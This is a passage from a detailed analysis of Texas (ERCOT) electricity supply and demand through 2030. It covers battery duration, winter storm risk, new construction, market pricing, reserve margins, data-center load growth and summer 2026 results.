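| Gas | 1,700 | 90% | 1,530 |
| Wind | 1,100 | 8% | 88 |
| Total | 10,000 | 29% | 2,862 |

Gas makes up 17% of the installed capacity and more than half of the effective capacity. Replacing the two-hour batteries with four-hour ones would add about 1,000 MW of effective capacity. The 29% figure would not apply to a much larger build-out, because each additional solar farm, wind farm or short-duration battery contributes less than the one before.

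### How long the batteries last

Texas had batteries that could deliver up to 19,693 MW in March 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how long they can run. Almost all the batteries that Carden and colleagues counted for summer 2025 last one or two hours at full power, averaging about 1.6 hours. Those now waiting to connect are designed for about 2.4 hours. Operators can make a battery last longer by running it below full power, so a two-hour battery lasts four hours at half power.

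Batteries are often enough on a summer evening. They are needed from sunset until demand drops toward midnight, and solar power recharges them the next day.

An ordinary winter morning looks even easier. Demand spikes for a few hours around sunrise, and ERCOT counts 38% of battery capacity, compared with 23% on an August night. Carden and colleagues credit a two-hour battery with about 60% on winter mornings. (That figure is an average for the whole fleet, while their 27% for summer evenings applies to the next battery added, so the two are not directly comparable.)

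A cold spell of several days is much harder for batteries to cover. Demand stays high through the night, so there may be little spare power for recharging, and batteries perform worse in extreme cold. In a low-battery scenario for February 2026, ERCOT assumed that a fleet of 15,593 MW would supply 5,371 MW. It based this figure on how much charge batteries held on days of low reserves in February 2024, with a deduction for the cold.

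In the February 2021 storm, outages of up to 20 GW lasted almost three days. The whole battery fleet of August 2026, fully charged, could replace 20 GW for about two hours.

### Winter storms

Gas plants provide more than half of the capacity available on a winter morning. After many of them failed in the 2021 storm, Texas required plants to prepare for cold weather, and ERCOT's inspectors began their fifth winter of checks in late 2025 (ERCOT, 2025).

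Reserve margins are a poor guide to this risk. For a typical morning in February 2026, ERCOT calculated a margin of 52.8% and a 1.1% chance of an emergency. When it ran the same model with a severe storm and demand of 96.7 GW, the chance of rotating outages was 54.3%. ERCOT put the probability of demand that high at well under 1%. But the fleet was the same in both cases, and the margin for the typical morning did not show how likely outages would be under the more severe conditions.

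A less severe storm tested the grid from 23 to 26 January 2026. Ice disabled about 13.5 GW of wind capacity, according to ERCOT (2026), but Utility Dive reported that there were no systemwide outages or appeals to save power. Lower demand and stronger wind on the evening of 25 January let operators save battery charge for the next morning.

On 25 January ERCOT obtained a federal emergency order, citing a significant risk of emergency conditions (ERCOT, *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order*, 2026). That evening a large generating unit in Central Texas failed, overloading power lines between San Antonio and Houston. ERCOT ran mobile generators and an aging unit that it had kept open under contract. Warnken and Olson credit ERCOT's measures with preventing local rotating outages.

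Customers also made the storm easier to manage. Demand peaked at 75.6 GW, about 9 GW less than ERCOT had prepared for. ERCOT estimated that oil and gas operations cut their use by 4.2 GW, crypto mines by 4.1 GW, and data centers by only 0.17 GW. Some of the oil and gas reduction may have come from wells that shut down in the cold, which would also have reduced the fuel supply. If data centers account for most new demand and behave as they did in January, a similar storm in 2030 will be harder to get through.

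NERC, the North American reliability body, considers the continent's grid better prepared for the winter of 2026–27 than before. Parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England are among the places where fuel and transmission problems most need watching, according to *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026). ERCOT's preliminary outlook is for a generally mild season, but forecasters quoted in *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter* (Trapnell) warn that winter peaks depend on short cold outbreaks, which can happen even in a mild season.

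### What developers plan to build

According to Vegas's July slides, developers had 1,949 active requests to connect new generation on 30 June 2026, totaling 462,785 MW. Storage accounted for 171 GW, solar for 162 GW, gas for 78 GW and wind for 48 GW. As with data centers, a request does not guarantee that a project will be built.

Recent construction gives a rough idea of how much of the queue will be finished. ERCOT's capacity grew by more than 11 GW in the year to late 2025. It grew by another 9 GW between the February and August outlooks, an annual pace of about 18 GW, although developers try to finish before summer, so the second half of the year may be slower. Four years at those rates would add 44 to 73 GW by summer 2030, about a tenth to a sixth of the queue. If 29% of that counts as effective capacity, as in the worked example, the gain would be 13 to 21 GW before any retirements,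 somewhat less than Goldman's 6% a year would require.

Gas plants would help most at 9 p.m., but they are the hardest to build. Few manufacturers make the best large turbines, and Ascend also reports permit delays and shortages of construction contractors and high-voltage equipment.

The state has tried to add supply through the Texas Energy Fund, which lends public money to developers of gas plants. The Texas Tribune (2025) put the program at $10 billion, and in early 2025 ERCOT modeled a scenario in which it delivered 9,720 MW without delays. Some applicants have since dropped out, and Ascend names the turbine shortage as a key reason. Shortly before the August outlook, two turbines with state loans got permission to connect. They total 408 MW, about 4% of what ERCOT had modeled.

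Federal policy is working against solar and wind. ERCOT's planners expect the tax incentives for both to expire at the end of 2027 (*2026 LTSA Update Current Trends Capacity Expansion Results*, 2025). Projects that started construction by early July 2026 can still qualify if they finish later, so developers will probably rush to complete solar farms and then slow down. Batteries keep their tax credit into the 2030s, but only if developers limit the equipment they buy from companies linked to China. One of the US tariffs on Chinese grid batteries also rose from 7.5% to 25% in January 2026.

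Losing some solar farms would barely change effective capacity at 9 p.m., though it would leave less cheap midday power for charging batteries. Higher battery prices would have a larger effect, especially if developers respond by building batteries that run for fewer hours.

### Can high prices pay for new plants?

Texas relies on scarcity prices to attract investment. Since ERCOT changed its real-time market in December 2025, it no longer calculates a separate surcharge for shortages. It now selects energy and reserves together, and the energy price directly includes the value of scarce reserves, according to *ERCOT IMM Monthly Reports to PUCT* (2026) by Potomac Economics, the market's independent monitor.

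Brent Nelson, who leads market intelligence at Ascend, sees two realistic outcomes. Either scarcity prices stay too low to pay for new plants and Texas runs short of power, or they rise enough to pay for the plants and customers face an affordability crisis, because every generator receives the high price. His colleague Robert LaFaso said lenders have pulled back from batteries whose revenues fell short of expectations. Many lenders now want a contract that guarantees income.

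The summer of 2026 supports part of this argument. Wamsted and Feaster (2026) report in *Despite Record Summer Demand, Solar, Storage Kept ERCOT Prices Low* that prices were low and stable despite record demand. A gas plant that depends on a few very expensive hours would have earned little.

But a well-supplied market should also have low prices, and investors have added a great deal of capacity to the Texas market without payments for future availability. If they build too much, they lose money and customers get cheap power. On this view, the high prices in Nelson's second outcome are how the market corrects a shortage, and paying plants in advance to be available would make customers cover the cost of bad forecasts.

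Recent investment weakens this defense. Between the two outlooks, installed batteries grew by 4.7 GW and solar by 3.2 GW, but gas by only 1.3 GW. The market clearly pays for solar farms and short-duration batteries, but it is not yet clear that it can pay for enough plants that run late into the night. Lawmakers would have had less reason to create the Texas Energy Fund if they had trusted the market to pay for those plants. Regulators told state senators in July that Texas needs more gas power for the hours after sunset (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*).

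Politics makes the problem worse because the PUCT cut the maximum price after the 2021 storm, and investors have to consider that it might do so again just when a new plant is starting to pay off. One alternative under discussion would require large customers to bring their own new generation. Nelson thinks this could keep supply in step with demand but could also hurt existing generators and make investors more uncertain about policy.

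Texas has chosen a smaller change, the Dispatchable Reliability Reserve Service. In 2023 the legislature ordered ERCOT to create it. ERCOT's board adopted the rules on 2 June 2026, and the PUCT approved them on 9 July. ERCOT will buy the service competitively from plants that can start or raise their output on request. It will use them when net demand is higher than forecast or when wind and solar fall short, mainly in the evening.

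The service gives such plants another source of income but doesn't guarantee it over the life of a loan. Five members of an ERCOT committee, from the independent generators and electric cooperatives, voted against the rules in April. Several argued that the service should help Texas meet a broader reliability standard instead of only dealing with day-to-day surprises. In June, ERCOT was still working out how batteries would take part.

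### The official reserve-margin reports

ERCOT's main forecast of spare capacity is its *Capacity, Demand and Reserves* report, which normally appears every May and December. It gives reserve margins for the next five years at both peak demand and net peak demand. ERCOT (2025) considers the margin at net peak the better indicator of risk.

The December 2025 edition projected shrinking margins because demand was growing faster than dispatchable supply, according to ERCOT (2026). For summer 2030, it forecast demand of 138 GW at 5 p.m. and 126 GW at 9 p.m. The 9 p.m. figure was 45 GW higher than in 2026. New large loads accounted for 47.8 GW of the 2030 forecast, and 28.2 GW of that had no signed connection agreement.

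ERCOT applies a stricter test to new power plants than to new demand. It counts a plant only if the developer has signed an agreement, told the utility to start building the connection and put up enough money to pay for that work. Gas plants also need their air permits. Texas RE's *Capacity, Demand, and Reserves Report* attributes the looser treatment of demand to House Bill 5066. This difference makes the margins look worse in later years, because the forecast includes data centers that may never open and leaves out plants that developers could still finish in time.

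In February 2025, ERCOT projected a power shortfall of 32.4% by summer 2029, the Tribune reported. In alternative scenarios with slower demand growth and faster construction, including the plants with state loans, there was mostly enough power.

ERCOT skipped the May 2026 edition with the PUCT's permission. Waiting for the adjusted demand forecast would have delayed that edition until September or October, and PUCT staff saw little value in publishing it so close to the December edition. The December 2025 report is therefore still the latest, and it predates both the 368 GW forecast and the attempt to correct it.

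In a newer assessment, from January 2026, NERC rated ERCOT and five other areas as high risk for 2026–2030, according to Power Magazine. The rating generally means that at some point in that period an area would exceed a limit of about one day of outages in ten years. For Texas, the riskiest times are summer evenings, with a peak at 9 p.m., and winter mornings and evenings, according to Texas RE's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. NERC found that the near-term outlook had improved since its previous assessment, but large loads would add to the risk in later years, including in spring and autumn.

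Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, argue that NERC may have overstated the danger. They think it gave too little credit to plants that are likely to connect and to power from neighboring regions, and that demand forecasts may be too high. The point about neighboring regions hardly applies to Texas, but the other two do. NERC's summer assessment was also more positive about the state, according to Foley & Lardner's *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print*, except for far West Texas, where power lines may be unable to bring in enough electricity when local wind and solar output is low.

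Texas now has its own reliability standard, which requires ERCOT to simulate the grid for 2026 and 2029 and check how often outages would occur, how large they would be and how long they would last. Outages should happen no more than about once in ten years, and no more than 1% of them may last 12 hours or longer. If the grid doesn't meet the standard, ERCOT has to propose changes to the market, which could reopen the argument over how to pay for new plants. The first assessment is due in 2026, but ERCOT expected the late demand forecast to delay it.

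## Comparing demand with supply through 2030

In its warning, Goldman compares demand growth of more than 9% a year through 2030 with growth in effective capacity of 6% a year. Anyone can recalculate the demand rate from public figures, but the result depends heavily on the starting year. Whether growth at that rate would cause a shortage also depends on how much spare capacity Texas has at the start.

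### Rebuilding the 9%

Goldman appears to calculate its growth rates from the 2025 peak, which ERCOT (2025) put at 83,679 MW. Five years of growth at 5.2% would raise the peak to about 108 GW. Another 20 GW of new large loads would bring it to about 128 GW, equivalent to growth of 8.8% a year.

That is slightly below Goldman's figure. Adding 10% of the medium loads as well, about 1.3 GW, raises the rate to just over 9%. Goldman Sachs also estimated that the 20 GW would add more than four percentage points to annual growth. The 20 GW adds about 3.6 points if spread over five years and about 4.5 if spread over four, so the analysts may have combined a five-year rate for the baseline with a four-year rate for the large loads.

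How much of their capacity the new sites use matters more. In the 10% case, 20 GW of requests adds 20 GW of peak demand. But in its national forecast, published nine days later, Goldman Sachs assumed that data centers use 70% of their capacity. At that rate, the same sites would add 14 GW, and demand would grow by 7.7% a year. Developers would have to finish about 29 GW of sites, or 14% of what utilities reported, to add the full 20 GW.

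Texas data centers and other large loads have so far used even less of what they asked for. ERCOT had approved 9,456 MW of large loads to switch on by July 2026 (ERCOT 2026). The sites' individual peaks that month added up to 4,370 MW, or 46% of the approved amount. Many of the sites are new and still adding equipment, so the share should rise.

### A jump in the first year

Most of the baseline's growth to 2030 comes from a 17% rise between the 2025 peak and ERCOT's forecast for 2026. After that, it grows by less than 3% each year through 2030.

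Part of the jump comes from comparing a mild summer with a forecast for a hot one. According to ERCOT's *2026 Summer Weather and Operations Outlook* (2026), the summer of 2025 was warm but not extreme, which held down the peak, and large customers' usual cuts in power use lowered it by about another 4.3 GW. ERCOT expected a peak of 92.2 GW for 2026. Adding back 4.3 GW of cuts gives 96.5 GW, close to the baseline, so the April forecast may describe demand before customers cut back.

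ERCOT had reason to think its baseline was high. When it released the forecast in April, it was also projecting a summer peak of 90.5 to 98 GW, Utility Dive reported. The baseline was at the top of that range.

### How many new large loads would it take?

If supply grows by 6% a year, demand can grow at the same rate without reducing the reserve margin. Peak demand could then rise from its 2025 level to 112 GW in 2030. ERCOT's baseline accounts for 107.3 GW of that, which leaves 4 to 5 GW for new large loads before demand outgrows supply.

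This is a very low bar, at little more than 2% of the 200 GW that utilities reported. The sites that already had approval in July 2026 could add about 5 GW to that month's demand if they all ran at full power. (Some of them had run harder in earlier months, so not all of the 5 GW would be new.)

The threshold is higher if the calculation starts from the July 2026 peak of 91.1 GW. Four years of 6% growth from that peak give 115 GW. If ERCOT's baseline for 2030 is right, that leaves room for 7.8 GW of new large loads. But ERCOT's baseline for 2026 was 7 GW above the actual peak, and that error may carry over into later years. Adding the 9.2 GW increase ERCOT expects from 2026 to 2030 to the actual peak gives a 2030 baseline of 100.3 GW, which would leave room for almost 15 GW.

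| Starting point | Baseline in 2030 (GW) | Baseline growth per year | Growth per year with 20 GW of large loads | Large loads that bring growth to 6% (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2025 peak, 83.7 GW | 107.3 | 5.1% | 8.7% | 4.7 |
| ERCOT's baseline for 2026, 98.1 GW | 107.3 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 16.5 |
| Actual 2026 peak, 91.1 GW, with ERCOT's baseline for 2030 | 107.3 | 4.2% | 8.7% | 7.8 |
| Actual 2026 peak, 91.1 GW, plus ERCOT's expected increase | 100.3 | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.7 |

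With 20 GW of new large loads, demand outgrows supply from every starting point. Goldman's analysts were right about the direction, but the gap between the two growth rates ranges from 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The last row is probably the fairest, because it starts from a recent hot summer and does not carry forward a forecast that was too high. That row still requires less than a quarter of the 65 GW that qualified as Base Load in July.

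The 6% for supply is harder to check because it depends on which plants the analysts counted and how they discounted them, but another forecast is close. Rose (2026), in *GridSite ERCOT Winter 2026 Forecast Shows Lower Prices Compared to Previous Release*, projected that firm capacity, a similar measure, would rise 5.9% a year, from 100 GW in 2026 to 133 GW in 2031. Most of the increase comes from gas plants and batteries. Rose, who works at the data company Yes Energy, assumed that developers would stretch their current plans to meet demand, so the forecast already includes some of the faster response that Goldman's analysts were hoping for.

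### From growth rates to spare capacity

Demand can outgrow supply for years if a grid starts with plenty of spare capacity. In Goldman's 10% case, supply grows by 34% over five years and demand by 53%. At those rates, a grid that starts with a reserve margin of 20% ends with about 5%, and one that starts with 30% ends with about 14%. To finish above Goldman's critical level of 15%, a grid would have to start with more than 31%.

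Goldman's analysts supported their case for 2030 with growth rates but gave no starting margin for Texas. Their figures for the whole US, published by the brokerage Interactive Brokers, show effective spare capacity falling from 26% to 19% in five years. The public article of 20 May lists Tennessee, New England and Florida as already critically tight but leaves out Texas, so the analysts presumably put the state's margin above 15%.

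ERCOT's figures allow several estimates:

- ERCOT expected to have at least 104,850 MW of capacity for the summer of 2026, according to ERCOT (2026). Set against the actual peak of 91.1 GW, that is a margin of 15%.
- ERCOT's own margin for the peak hour of that summer was 18.3%, as Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) reports from the December 2025 reserves report. ERCOT had forecast higher demand than this, so the larger margin probably reflects its practice of subtracting customers who have agreed to cut their use.
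- During the record peak, the grid had more than 20 GW to spare among the plants committed to run, Cobler reported. That is about 22%, but it was late afternoon and solar output was high.

None of these is near 31%. Unless Goldman's analysts measure capacity much more generously than ERCOT does, their 10% case ends below 15%.

ERCOT may also be about to adopt a stricter standard. It gives NERC a reference margin, the level of spare capacity it considers sufficient for the season's peak. According to Hanson and colleagues, ERCOT has been using 13.75% but has provisionally submitted 22% for summer and 20% for winter, based on trial simulations of the 2026 grid. If the higher figures stand, a 15% margin would be well short of what ERCOT thinks Texas needs. They may not be directly comparable with older margins, though, because the right target depends on how planners count solar, wind and batteries.

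Demand growth at 9 p.m., the hardest hour to supply, matters more than growth at the 5 p.m. peak. Data centers run around the clock, so they add as much demand at 9 p.m. as at 5 p.m., but the percentage increase is larger at 9 p.m. because total demand is lower then. In the forecasts that Warnken and Olson presented, demand from 2026 to 2030 grows by 10% a year at 5 p.m. and by 11.6% a year at 9 p.m. A comparison based on peak demand therefore understates how quickly demand grows at 9 p.m.

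The tightest year could also come before 2030. The same forecasts show peak demand rising by 17 GW between 2027 and 2028, the largest increase of any year. In ERCOT's December 2025 report, which includes new demand more readily than new plants, the reserve margin turns negative in 2028. Rose assumed that half of the planned large loads in that forecast would never materialize, and still projected single-digit margins in 2028 and 2029. Rose expected generation to catch up after that, bringing the margin to about 14% in 2031.

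### Can demand exceed supply at all?

Ascend Analytics expects peak demand to reach 120 GW in 2030, well below the 138 GW in ERCOT's older adjusted forecast. Its analysts think Texas cannot build plants fast enough to supply the power developers want, and Brent Nelson told Utility Dive that demand won't come online if it can't be met. The usual complaint is that developers' requests are speculative, but Ascend's analysts think the developers really do want the power.

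On this view, some data centers will wait for power, so a shortage would cause later opening dates and higher power prices rather than blackouts. A forecaster therefore should not compare supply with the demand from every data center that developers would like to open, because the resulting negative margins will never occur.

Ascend's forecast also includes delays and a 55.4% success rate for proposed loads. Ascend cannot have applied that rate to everything utilities reported, because 55.4% of 200 GW is more than the current record peak. It probably started from a much shorter list of projects.

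Ascend's analysts are skeptical of ERCOT's forecasts, but their own number gives Goldman's warning a good deal of support. Growth from 91.1 GW to 120 GW in four years is 7.1% a year, which is faster than Goldman expects supply to grow. The 120 GW figure also matches Goldman's 10% case if that case starts from the actual 2026 peak. Adding ERCOT's expected baseline growth and 20 GW of large loads to that peak gives 120.3 GW. Ascend expects reserve margins to stay healthy through 2026 and then tighten.

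The two firms disagree more about what happens next. For Ascend's limit to work, something has to stop a finished data center from connecting when generation is scarce. High prices might not be enough, because developers care more about getting power soon than about its cost. Other customers would also have to pay those prices. Regulators could make new sites wait or require them to bring their own power plants, but that decision has to be made before a site switches on; otherwise, the data center connects and the reserve margin falls.

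Nelson pointed out that generating power on site would relieve some of the pressure on transmission lines. It would not avoid the shortage of gas turbines, because data center developers need the same turbines as power companies.

### The case for too much supply

The opposite outcome in Goldman's note requires demand to fall short of forecasts, supply to grow faster than expected, or both. Supply has already grown quickly. Between 2023 and July 2026, solar capacity on the ERCOT grid rose from 22.2 GW to 41.2 GW and battery capacity from 5.1 GW to 21.6 GW, according to *Despite Record Summer Demand, Solar, Storage Kept ERCOT Prices Low*. Batteries were charging during the hour of record demand because the grid had spare reserves. An analyst at S&P Global attributed the lack of price spikes to new supply outpacing demand growth that summer.

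Modo Energy, which analyzes power markets for battery investors, makes the fullest case for a surplus in its *ERCOT Market Outlook Report* (2026). Modo cut its forecast of peak demand in 2027 by 8 GW in one quarter because ERCOT's new study process would delay data centers. It expected developers to add 41.5 GW of solar and batteries in 2026 and 2027, which would keep supply ahead of demand and reduce what those projects earn. Modo forecasts that peak demand will reach 129 GW in 2040, while in Goldman's 10% case it reaches about that level in 2030.

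Texas could easily run short of power at 9 p.m. even with a surplus at 2 p.m., because the 41.5 GW would supply much less after dark. ERCOT's consultants credit new plants with only part of their capacity on a summer evening. At those rates, the 41.5 GW would add about 3 GW of effective capacity if it were all solar and 11 GW if it were all two-hour batteries, and the true figure lies in between. Demand growth of 6% a year would require about 13 GW over the same two years, so gas plants or longer-lasting batteries would have to supply the rest.

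If developers keep building at the recent pace, they would add roughly 13 to 21 GW of effective capacity by the summer of 2030. Together with the 104.85 GW that ERCOT expected for 2026, this would support a peak of 102 to 110 GW with a 15% margin. Baseline demand, measured from the actual 2026 peak, would take up 100.3 GW of that, leaving room for 2 to 9 GW of new large loads if no existing plant retires. A surplus by Goldman's standard would therefore require that very few data centers open or that developers add capacity considerably faster.

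Modo's forecast also suggests that Texas could get both of Goldman's outcomes, one after the other. Solar farms and batteries are quick to build, so a surplus arrives first and prices fall. Developers then build more slowly while demand keeps growing, so the market tightens. Modo expects average wholesale prices to peak near $128 per megawatt-hour in 2033.

If Texas overbuilds, investors would bear most of the loss from surplus power plants, but customers pay for transmission lines through their bills. In July 2026 utilities had about $55.5 billion of transmission projects in planning or under construction, and ERCOT was reviewing another $22.9 billion. Not all of these lines are for data centers, but other customers would have to pay for any built for a site that never opens.

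### "Marginal" in 2027, "critical" in 2030

Goldman said in May that the Texas power market would tighten marginally through 2027 and be critically tight by 2030. Both statements can be right under the analysts' assumptions.

Goldman Sachs wrote that the data center capacity scheduled for Texas in 2027 exceeds the 8.5 GW that the whole country added in 2025. If 50% to 60% of 8.5 GW opens on time and runs at 70% of capacity, it would add 3 to 3.6 GW of demand. ERCOT expects baseline demand to grow by another 2.8 GW that year. Together, these increases would raise demand by 6% to 7%, only slightly faster than supply, and the reserve margin would fall by about one percentage point or less. The fall could be somewhat larger because more than 8.5 GW is scheduled.

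Most of the growth in the 10% case comes after 2027. Ten percent of what utilities reported for that year is less than 5 GW, so more than 15 GW of the 20 GW would have to arrive between then and 2030. If Texas starts only a little above 15%, as ERCOT's figures suggest, a slow decline to 2027 followed by a faster one would match what the analysts described.

The outlook to 2027 has much stronger evidence behind it than the one for 2030. It uses a commercial database that tracks individual data centers through permits, company announcements and satellite images. For 2030, the analysts relied on ERCOT's list of requests and a round figure of 10%, because developers have not yet started building most of the relevant sites. The analysts acknowledged that delays could reduce growth and unannounced projects could add to it. They also thought heavy spending might shorten construction to as little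 as a year, in which case a data center that opens in 2030 may not appear in any schedule until 2029.

### Four illustrations for 2030

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. Each starts from the 2026 peak of 91.1 GW and runs for four years. Each has two results, one for a starting margin of 15%, based on ERCOT's expected capacity, and one for 22%, based on the spare capacity during the record peak.

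| Scenario | Peak in 2030 (GW) | Supply growth per year | Margin in 2030, starting from 15% | Margin in 2030, starting from 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman's 10% case, with ERCOT's baseline for 2030 | 127 | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| The same demand, with faster construction | 127 | 8% | 12% | 19% |
| Ascend's demand forecast | 120 | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| 5 GW of new large loads on the lower baseline, with faster construction | 105 | 8% | 35% | 44% |

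Texas ends up critically tight in three of the four scenarios if the starting margin is 15%, but in only one if it is 22%. The 15% margin is the better guide to reliability because it is close to the one ERCOT calculated for a late August evening, when solar farms supply nothing.

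## Checking the forecasts against summer 2026

Demand on the ERCOT grid peaked at 91.1 GW on 22 July 2026, 6.6% above the previous record of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* (Rosenthal and Hast, 2026) reported on 18 August that ERCOT expected demand to exceed the July peak every day from 20 to 24 August, by nearly 1 GW at most. Demand did not exceed it on any of those days, and the July record still stood when *Despite Record Summer Demand, Solar, Storage Kept ERCOT Prices Low* appeared on 2 November.

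ERCOT's seasonal forecast was only 1.2% too high. Dan Woodfin, its vice president of system operations, told the board in June to expect a peak of about 92.2 GW, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas grid operators project confidence despite anticipated record demand* (2026). The long-term baseline from April, 98.1 GW, was 7.6% too high. Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* reports that Woodfin expected large customers to cut their use by a little over 4 GW, but adding that to the actual peak still leaves the baseline about 3 GW too high.

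The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was further off. In October 2025 it forecast that ERCOT's demand would grow by 14% in the first nine months of 2026, according to BIC Magazine's *ERCOT increasingly meets rising demand*. It later lowered its forecast, Utility Dive reported, but in February it still expected growth to average 10% a year through 2027. Actual growth was about 5% across January, May, June, July and August combined. Demand in the other four months would have had to grow by more than a quarter for growth over the nine months to reach 14%.

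### Energy use month by month

The table uses ERCOT's monthly overviews for October and November 2025 and for January, May, June and July 2026. For August, it compares the 54.4 million megawatt-hours that Wamsted and Feaster report with ERCOT's total for August 2025. The last column spreads the extra energy evenly over the hours of the month.

| Month | Energy use against a year earlier | Peak (MW) | Peak a year earlier (MW) | Change in average demand (GW) |
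|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | +4.4% | 75,889 | 72,550 | +2.3 |
| November 2025 | +5.3% | 64,698 | 60,174 | +2.5 |
| January 2026 | −1.7% | 75,572 | 77,482 | −0.9 |
| May 2026 | +1.6% | 77,822 | 78,399 | +0.9 |
| June 2026 | +4.7% | 82,772 | 77,396 | +2.9 |
| July 2026 | +7.7% | 91,134 | 81,734 | +5.0 |
| August 2026 | about +10% | below July's | 83,679 | +6.7 |

Demand stayed high for weeks after the July peak. According to the EIA analysis *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026), it averaged a record 74.5 GW in the week ending 22 August. That was 10% above the highest weekly average of summer 2025 and 6% above the previous record, set in 2023. Average demand exceeded the 2023 record in each of the six weeks through 29 August.

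A widely reported figure for the previous winter is harder to reconcile with the table. Demand in Texas grew by 9% in the six months to March 2026, nearly five times the US average, according to data from the equipment maker Hitachi Energy cited in Kearney (2026), *Texas power demand growth nearly five times the broader US, report says*. ERCOT's figures for October, November and January are all well below 9%, so demand in December, February and March would have had to grow by roughly 15% for the six months to average 9%. Hitachi may have used a different measure or comparison period. Its figure is also unrelated to Goldman's 9%, which is a yearly growth rate for peak demand through 2030.

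### Heat or data centers?

Peak demand grew only 2.1% a year from the 2023 record to 2026. The 8.9% rise from 2025 to 2026 looks like the growth Goldman's analysts described, but the summer of 2025 was mild, and a peak depends heavily on the weather in a single hour. The August 2025 peak was 1.8% lower than a year earlier, although energy use that month was slightly higher.

Customers' decisions also affect the peak. *Another Record Bites the Dust* (2026), by the grid-data company Grid Status, suggests that some large customers stopped making their usual cuts in power use after 22 July because they thought demand would not exceed that day's peak later in the month.

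ERCOT's published demand figures have also left out battery charging since December 2025. Grid Status found that total demand including charging was higher on 30 July than on the day of the official record. Batteries used to charge very little at peak demand because power was expensive then, but in late July 2026 it was cheap enough that they sometimes drew more than 2 GW.

Monthly energy use is a better guide, because data centers run day and night in every season. If they had caused most of the summer's growth, the increase should have been nearly as large in May as in August. Instead, average demand rose year on year by 0.9 GW in May and 6.7 GW in August. Nobody switched on 6 GW of data centers in those three months, so most of the difference must be due to heat, although differences in weather between the two Mays could have hidden some growth.

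ERCOT's count of large loads also suggests that most of the rise in peak demand came from other users. The peak rose by 8.4 GW between June and July, while the sum of the highest demand at each approved large site rose by only 0.4 GW. The peak was 7.5 GW higher than in 2025. Axios reports that crypto miners had added about 0.47 GW since September 2025 and that ERCOT expected data centers and other large users to add another 1.73 GW by September 2026. Even if all of these additions had been running at full power on 22 July, they would explain less than a third of the increase from 2025.

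Heat only partly explains the record demand. Texas used more power than ever on 22 July, when the population-weighted average temperature across the ERCOT area reached 91.5°F, according to S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026). That was almost 6 degrees above normal but 2.3 degrees below the record from July 2022. Analysts quoted in the article credit population growth, the oil and gas industry and data centers.

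Grid Status compared demand at similar temperatures in each part of the grid, which removes much of the effect of the weather, and found that demand in South Central Texas had risen by several gigawatts. Growth was also clear in the South and West. In the West, Grid Status points to OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene. Peak demand at two substations next to the site rose by about 0.4 GW from 2025, the largest new load in Texas so far in 2026, according to FactSet's *ERCOT prices remain steady despite record load* (2026). The increase is large for a small region but less than half a percent of the statewide peak. FactSet also identified growth at a gas export terminal and a steel mill.

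In its November *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the EIA assumes that summer 2027 will be milder across the US. Milder weather could lower the Texas peak even if data centers keep growing.

### How close the grid came to trouble

ERCOT had put the chance of an energy emergency on the peak day at less than 1% for July and 6% for August. The August figure was lower than the 8.51% it had calculated for a January morning in 2025. In its May, June and July notices, ERCOT neither declared an energy emergency nor asked people to save power. Most of the June and July notices concerned late market results or solar storms, and the one in May followed storm damage in the Rio Grande Valley. Prices also stayed stable through August, which would be unlikely in an emergency. A calm August is only weak evidence about whether the 6% forecast was accurate, since an accurate 6% forecast would also be followed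 by no emergency 94% of the time.

The evening of 22 July was a harder test for the grid than the peak itself. *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record, exceeding 91 GW* (Mey, 2026) reports that gas plants supplied 48% of the power and solar farms 32% at 6 p.m. As the sun went down, with wind output very low, net demand reached 75.7 GW at around 8 p.m. The previous record was 68.4 GW, set on a cold morning in February 2025.

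Batteries supplied 11.4 GW at 8 p.m. and set a record of almost 12 GW that day. In summer 2025 they had averaged only 4 GW at that hour. ERCOT's August outlook assumed that gas, coal and nuclear plants could provide about 65 GW after ordinary breakdowns, nearly 11 GW less than net demand that evening. If the plants had provided only that much in July, the batteries would have covered the gap with less than 1 GW to spare. Real-time prices stayed low at 8 p.m., so the grid probably had a larger margin than this.

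At 9 p.m. batteries were still meeting 11.9% of demand. Their output fell around 10 p.m., and the real-time price briefly reached the day's high of $378 per megawatt-hour. This fits ERCOT's view that the greatest risk now comes after 9 p.m. But $378 is far below the $5,000 cap, so the grid was not close to running out of power.

ERCOT also keeps extra plants running as a precaution. In July it ordered 22 generating units to run outside the normal market, mostly to secure enough capacity. The orders totaled 422 unit-hours, equivalent to one unit running for just over half the month, so they can explain only a small part of the calm.

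The grid can also come under strain on days without record demand. S&P Global notes that ERCOT declared an emergency on 6 September 2023, which was not a peak day, because demand was high and wind was weak. In 2026, one type of reserve cost up to $683 per megawatt-hour on the evening of 23 March, compared with $325 on the record day, 22 July, because many plants were out for spring maintenance in March.

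### Prices in the summer of 2026

Record demand barely affected wholesale power prices. In the day-ahead market, where buyers and sellers agree on prices the day before delivery, the daily peak price exceeded $125 per megawatt-hour on 75 of the 122 days from June to September 2023, Wamsted and Feaster found. In 2026 it did so on five days. The highest price was $4,213 in 2023 and $229 in 2026. At the moment of peak demand, the real-time price was nearly $2,400 in August 2023 and less than $30 in July 2026.

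In late 2025 the EIA forecast that large hourly price spikes in summer would raise the ERCOT North price by 45% in 2026, according to Electrical Contractor's *U.S. electricity prices expected to rise further in 2026*. Those spikes were mostly absent in summer 2026.

Reserves were also cheap. ERCOT spent $9.85 million on them in the day-ahead market in July 2026, slightly less than the $10.49 million ERCOT (2025) reported for July 2025, although peak demand was more than 11% higher. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because ERCOT has also bought reserves in real time since December 2025. Reserves cost more in spring, at $17.64 million in May (ERCOT's June report).

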